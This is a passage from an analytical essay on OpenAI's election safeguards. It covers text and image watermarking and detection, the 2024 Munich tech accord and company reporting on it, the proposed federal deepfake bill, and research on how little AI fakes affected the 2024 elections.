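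The new watermark, textGrain, works through word choice. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, then picks one partly at random. For each pick, textGrain prepares several adjusted sets of probabilities that average to the original ones, and a secret key decides which set the model uses. The text reads as ordinary prose, but a detector with the same key can test whether it follows the secret pattern more often than chance would explain.

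The detector needs a fairly long passage. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and in about 95% of passages twice as long. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that detection fell to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed. In a separate test across the EU's 24 official languages, OpenAI measured detection rates from 42% for Romanian to 69% for Spanish before it strengthened the signal in languages where detection was weaker.

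This solves only a small part of the problem for elections. Social media comments like Storm-2035's are generally too short for reliable detection. ChatGPT would also mark the operators' text only if the EU rollout covered them. Voters and most journalists can't check a suspicious passage, because OpenAI gives the detector only to approved research and similar institutions.

### Checking a picture in 2026

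For other media, OpenAI has a public tool on its website that checks uploaded images, audio files and PDFs for the company's C2PA credentials or a SynthID watermark. Unlike the 2024 classifier, the tool does not rely on a picture's appearance. If it finds neither signal, the result is inconclusive, because the file may have lost its signals or come from another company's generator.

A voter may therefore need to try several companies' tools, and many companies don't have one. In August 2026, Indicator found public detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of them.

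Many people will ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. For its 2026 study of election fakes, the Brennan Center gave AI-made images, audio and video back to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had made themselves. The researchers tested them again after a California law took effect that requires AI companies to put provenance data in their images and to offer free detection tools. The chatbots still failed, and Ahmed reports that most weren't checking for the required data.

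This failure looks easier to fix than most of the others here, at least for images that a company's own AI generated. If a chatbot ran its maker's detector on every uploaded picture, it would recognise many of those images without judging whether a hand or a shadow looked odd.

Chatbots have trouble with genuine pictures too. The Tow Center gave seven of them, including ChatGPT, ten photojournalists' images of news events. None correctly identified where the photographs came from, according to RNZ (2025).

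### Unlabelled tools and genuine pictures

Hajdu's objection about tools that don't mark their output still applies. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that OpenAI's credentials, watermarks and checking tool cover only its own products. Labels are therefore most likely to catch careless users and people who pass on a fake without knowing where it came from. This is still useful, because a fake can spread widely through people who believe it. But OpenAI now writes that provenance tools "aren't a complete solution to election-related deception".

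The best reply to this objection is to attach credentials to genuine material, a use Makanju mentions in her letter. Readers can verify a newspaper's digitally signed photograph no matter what tools forgers use, and a politician who calls the photograph fake has to explain the signature.

But signed photographs depend on the same platforms as signed fakes to preserve their credentials. An app that deletes the credentials from a Sora clip on upload can also delete them from a news photograph, and then readers can't use them to check where the photograph came from.

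OpenAI's marks could help someone pass off a real photograph as fake. They show that an OpenAI tool processed a file, but not how much it changed. A politician's ally could ask ChatGPT for a trivial edit to a genuine, damaging photograph, then cite the resulting watermark as evidence that AI made the whole picture. The photographer could rebut this with the original file, provided that the camera had signed it and someone had kept it.

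## The Munich accord and the outcome of the election year

Labels work only if AI developers and social networks cooperate, and the Munich accord put both kinds of company on one list of signatories.

### What the companies signed

The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines "Deceptive AI Election Content" as convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that fake the appearance, voice or actions of a candidate, election official or other key figure, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote.

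This definition excludes written text, so the accord doesn't apply to the articles and comments that Storm-2035 produced with ChatGPT, to a chatbot's wrong answer about voter registration, or to the one-to-one persuasion that worried Altman. It probably also excludes some pictures, such as a fake photograph of ballots in a dumpster, which shows no candidate or official and gives no false voting instructions. Yet ChatGPT's safeguards were weakest on voting scenes when the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested them.

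The signatories made eight commitments, which ran through 2024. They would develop technology such as watermarks and signed metadata, assess their models for election risks, look for deceptive content on their platforms, and respond to what they found. They would also share methods with each other, tell the public what they were doing, consult outside experts and support public education.

The accord's wording leaves companies a lot of discretion. They commit to taking "reasonable precautions" and to attaching provenance signals "where appropriate and technically feasible". Many of the concrete measures are only examples of what a company might do. The accord is voluntary and excludes research demos and products meant mainly for businesses. The Munich Security Conference added at the launch that the commitments apply only where they are relevant to a company's services. This mattered for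 OpenAI because the commitments on finding and handling deceptive content cover material on a company's own distribution platforms, and OpenAI did not run a social network in 2024.

Twenty companies signed at first, and the list on the Munich Security Conference's page for the accord later grew to 27. Midjourney and Telegram aren't on it.

The case for the accord is mostly about speed. Elections were already under way, and companies could sign a voluntary text in February without waiting for legislatures. The accord also gave competitors a common definition and list of tasks, and gave outsiders something specific to ask about. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, backed it on the day of the signing in *Statement of U.S. Sens. Mark R. Warner and Lindsey Graham* (2024).

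Critics responded just as quickly. Free Press' *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024) called the accord "more empty promises", and Accountable Tech (2024) said that the same companies had rushed out the technology with little regard for how it could amplify disinformation. The accord's text partly supports this criticism, since it has an end date but no deadlines for individual steps, measures of success, or penalty for a company that signs and then does nothing.

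### Makanju's reply to Warner

Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the accord's signatories on 14 May 2024. He told them that its impact would depend on how effective and durable their measures were (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments*, 2024). He asked them to answer nine questions by 24 May.

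Three of the questions were only for companies that distribute content, and the other six applied to OpenAI at least in part. Warner asked whether the company attached credentials to its output and required the same of businesses that built on its products. He asked about its public education work and how many people that had reached, its help for journalists and civil society, and its contact with candidates and election officials. He also asked about detection tools and how victims of impersonation could report misuse.

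Makanju answered on 29 May. The Brennan Center (2025) later rated every signatory's reply against the eight commitments, based only on what each company had written. The table matches her answers to the commitments and gives the ratings.

| Commitment | What Makanju reported | Brennan Center's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Develop protective technology | C2PA credentials on DALL·E 3 images, with Sora to follow; audio watermark in Voice Engine | Met |
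| Assess models for election risks | Nothing | Not met |
| Detect deceptive content | Image classifier, still in testing | Partly met |
| Respond to deceptive content | Rules against deceptive chatbots; referrals to official voting sites | Met |
| Cooperate across the industry | Seat on the C2PA steering committee; fund with Microsoft | Met |
| Inform the public | Usage rules; classifier access for outside testers | Partly met |
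| Consult civil society and experts | Roundtables; meetings with officials in several regions | Met |
| Support public awareness | Training through the Microsoft fund | Met |

Makanju gave specifics about provenance. She said OpenAI had met with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and had talked to policymakers and election officials in Europe, India, South Korea and Mexico.

She also explained who would use the education fund. The International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance would train election authorities, civil society groups and journalists around the world. Partnership on AI would improve its guidelines for making and sharing synthetic media, and an AARP affiliate would teach Americans over 50 the basics of AI. She didn't give the size of the fund, but OpenAI's entry in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024) put it at $2 million, a small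 sum for programmes on that scale. Google, another signatory, reported giving €25 million to a fund for fact-checkers.

The letter has almost no figures on results. Warner had asked how many people the education work was reaching, but Makanju described programmes that OpenAI was still building. She wrote that the classifier had "high accuracy", although the company had published its 98% detection rate three weeks earlier. She listed prohibitions and a way to report violations in the GPT Store, but didn't say how many reports OpenAI had received, how many accounts it had closed or how many people worked on enforcement. The reporting tool covers customised chatbots, so it only partly addresses Warner's question about victims of impersonation. Makanju also didn't answer his question about whether OpenAI required businesses that build on its models to attach content credentials.

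Some of the letter's omissions made OpenAI look less active than it was. Makanju left out DALL·E's refusal to depict real people, which she had described at Columbia in March and which was probably the company's most direct protection against candidate deepfakes. She also didn't mention influence operations, although OpenAI published its report on five of them in the same month as the letter. The letter is therefore an incomplete account of OpenAI's work, but it shows how little a signatory had to disclose.

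Senator Mark Warner assessed the companies' responses on 7 August in *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024), published by his office. He thanked the companies for their engagement but found "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement" of their policies. He said few companies had given users clear ways to report impersonation, and he saw little sustained work with local media and election officials. He was most worried about the lack of a standard way for companies to share information about harmful content. He criticized the signatories as a group rather than OpenAI specifically, but his complaints about enforcement and impersonation fit Makanju's letter well. Four companies, Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota, had not replied.

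### The Brennan Center's review

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) drew on three rounds of reporting: the replies to Warner, updates that companies wrote for the accord's website in September 2024, and answers to the center's own request that December. The center's researchers rated each company on each commitment in each round, then kept the best of the three ratings. They accepted the companies' claims without checking them.

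On this measure OpenAI met all eight commitments. It was also one of only six signatories that reported every time.

The perfect score looks weaker in detail. In May and again in September, OpenAI failed the commitment to assess its models. It passed only because of an email it sent in December, after the US election. In it, the company pointed to outside experts who probe its models for weaknesses and to the safety documents it publishes with new models. The Brennan Center's summary of the email mentions no test of election risks, the subject of the commitment. Anthropic had given much better evidence in September, when it reported testing its models before major elections in countries including India, South Africa and Mexico. It had also published its method and a set of evaluations.

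OpenAI's rating on detection similarly rose from "partly met" to "met" after the company told the center that it automatically rejects forbidden prompts. Rejecting prompts may prevent fakes, but it does not detect those already circulating. I read OpenAI's eight out of eight as a good mark for reporting but weak evidence of what the company achieved.

Other companies did worse. Fewer than half sent an update to the accord's website or answered the Brennan Center, and companies addressed an average of about two-thirds of the commitments across the three rounds. NetApp reported nothing in any round. The center blamed the accord's design, which had no mandatory reporting, no agreed metrics and no role for independent auditors. It proposed that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for audits. Audits would be especially useful for companies like OpenAI, whose figures on refused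 requests and banned accounts come from records that outsiders cannot see.

### The federal deepfake bill

OpenAI also said on the accord's website that it had endorsed several bills, including the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. A bipartisan group of senators led by Amy Klobuchar and Josh Hawley proposed the bill to ban materially deceptive AI-made audio, images and video of candidates for federal office. OpenAI endorsed it again in May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026).

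According to LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025), senators introduced the current version of the bill on 31 March 2025 and sent it to the Rules Committee. It was still there, unamended, in June 2026. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a companion bill in the House.

OpenAI gives up little by supporting the bill. As OpenAI describes it, the ban applies to people who knowingly distribute deceptive content about federal candidates, so the legal risk falls mainly on whoever spreads a fake rather than on the company whose tool made it. The ban also wouldn't cover the picture of ballots in the dumpster, since it shows no candidate.

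The bill could still apply to campaigns and parties, none of which signed the accord. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released AI-generated videos of a sitting senator and a Senate candidate. Under the bill, a court could decide whether videos like these are materially deceptive and therefore forbidden.

### After the accord expired

There is no clear sign that the companies renewed the accord after 2024. The last event listed on the Munich Security Conference's page is a roundtable in February 2025, where 25 people from companies, government, universities and civil society discussed the accord and the future of AI in elections. OpenAI's election plan for 2026 doesn't mention the accord.

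Senator Mark Warner sought new promises before the midterms in a March 2026 letter to 17 companies, including OpenAI and, this time, Midjourney. In the letter, reproduced in his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), he called the accord and similar voluntary efforts "imperfect and no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation". He also counted them among the only meaningful protections the country had as the federal government cut back its own support.

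He asked AI developers to add prominent visible watermarks, share their detection methods with platforms and news organisations, and open rapid-response channels for journalists who need to check a picture. He also repeated his 2024 request that victims of impersonation have a way to report it. OpenAI's plan, published two months later, partly meets these requests with invisible watermarks and a public checking tool, but it describes no reporting channel for victims.

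### What happened in the 2024 elections

Researchers who looked back at 2024 mostly agree that AI fakes did not decide a major election. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some of these were parody, and others were campaign material, such as a candidate's speech translated into a language the candidate didn't speak. A Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

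For the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making the same fake without AI, for example by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor, would never have cost more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", meaning misleading media made without AI, were seven times as common as AI-made content in misinformation about the US election. They conclude that demand matters more than supply, because people accept false stories that suit what they already believe, even if the stories don't look good.

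The database contains only cases that journalists noticed, so it provides little evidence about fakes that circulated in private groups or fooled everyone. The cost comparison also works better for one fake than for many. The street magician who made the Biden recording needed 20 minutes and $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. A few hundred dollars is trivial for a presidential campaign, but the expense would add up for someone who wanted a different fake for each of 500 local races.

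The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted viral cases of AI-generated content during the campaigns. It found 16 in the UK general election, as IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reported, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections together. The institute described the US volume as "far higher" though "still relatively moderate", according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024). It found no conclusive evidence that this content had meaningfully changed a result. Stockwell wrote in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* that this was because AI produced little of the misleading material in circulation and because the people who consumed deepfakes often agreed with them already.

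Felix Simon and Sacha Altay go further in *Don't Panic Yet*, arguing that fears about AI and elections were overblown from the start. They collect evidence from many countries. In India, researchers found AI-made content in fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages. Meta said that AI accounted for less than 1% of the election misinformation that fact-checkers reviewed on its platforms. Simon and Altay's main explanation for these findings is that voters are hard to persuade by any means. They cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments in which advertising and personal contact by campaigns had an average effect of zero on how Americans voted in general elections.

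Low counts of AI content depend on people recognising it, which gets harder as the fakes improve. Simon and Altay acknowledge that the data are poor but argue that a large effect would still have left traces, such as results far from the polls. That seems right. They accept that subtler effects remain possible, and a subtle effect could still matter in a close race. The experiments in which chatbots moved opposition voters by several points came out after their report. Those results don't show that anything similar happened in 2024, but they make me less confident that the older research on campaign advertising applies to conversations with a chatbot.

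### Harm that vote counts miss

An election can harm people even when the right candidate wins. Stockwell reports that some voters couldn't tell whether election material was real. In Britain, people wrongly accused a parliamentary candidate of being an AI invention because his profile picture looked edited, and he received online abuse, although no deepfake was involved. Stockwell blames exaggerated talk about AI threats for creating the conditions for such rumours. Makanju gave a similar warning at the Semafor summit.

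People also made deepfake pornography of female British politicians, several of whom said it had left them distressed or feeling sick. Stockwell warns that more cases could discourage women from running for office, an effect that no study of vote shares would detect. The accord was meant to address deception, and its definition fits these clips badly because a pornographic fake can humiliate a candidate even when every viewer knows it is fake.

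The threats also changed after 2024. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes attempts to reduce turnout, disinformation that is harder to debunk, and operations that plant false material where chatbots will pick it up.

### Why the quiet year doesn't vindicate the safeguards

There was no comparable set of elections without the rules, labels and accord, so it is hard to know how many damaging fakes people would have made without them. That makes it hard to show that these measures explain why 2024 went better than people feared, an explanation that would suit OpenAI.

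Other explanations fit the same facts. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about cheap fakes, most propagandists had no need for AI. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different account, in which influencers, political consultants and other creators made their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit legal and reputational risks. In that case, ordinary law and fear of embarrassment did much to limit deceptive uses of AI, and the $6 million fine over the New Hampshire calls may have been a better deterrent than any company's terms of use.

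The gaps in the safeguards are also a reason to doubt that they deserve most of the credit. Midjourney and StarryAI were far more permissive than ChatGPT in tests, so anyone whose request ChatGPT refused could use those tools instead. If refusals had been the main barrier to political deepfakes, the more permissive tools should have produced many of them.

The safeguards may still have prevented some fakes. ChatGPT rejected a quarter of a million requests before the US election, and some of the people who made them probably gave up instead of looking for another tool. Researchers could learn more by identifying which generators made the fakes that circulated. If generators with strict rules accounted for a much smaller share of political fakes than of AI images in general, the rules probably had some effect, though part of the difference would come from people switching tools. Provenance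 marks would make this much easier to study if platforms stopped deleting them.
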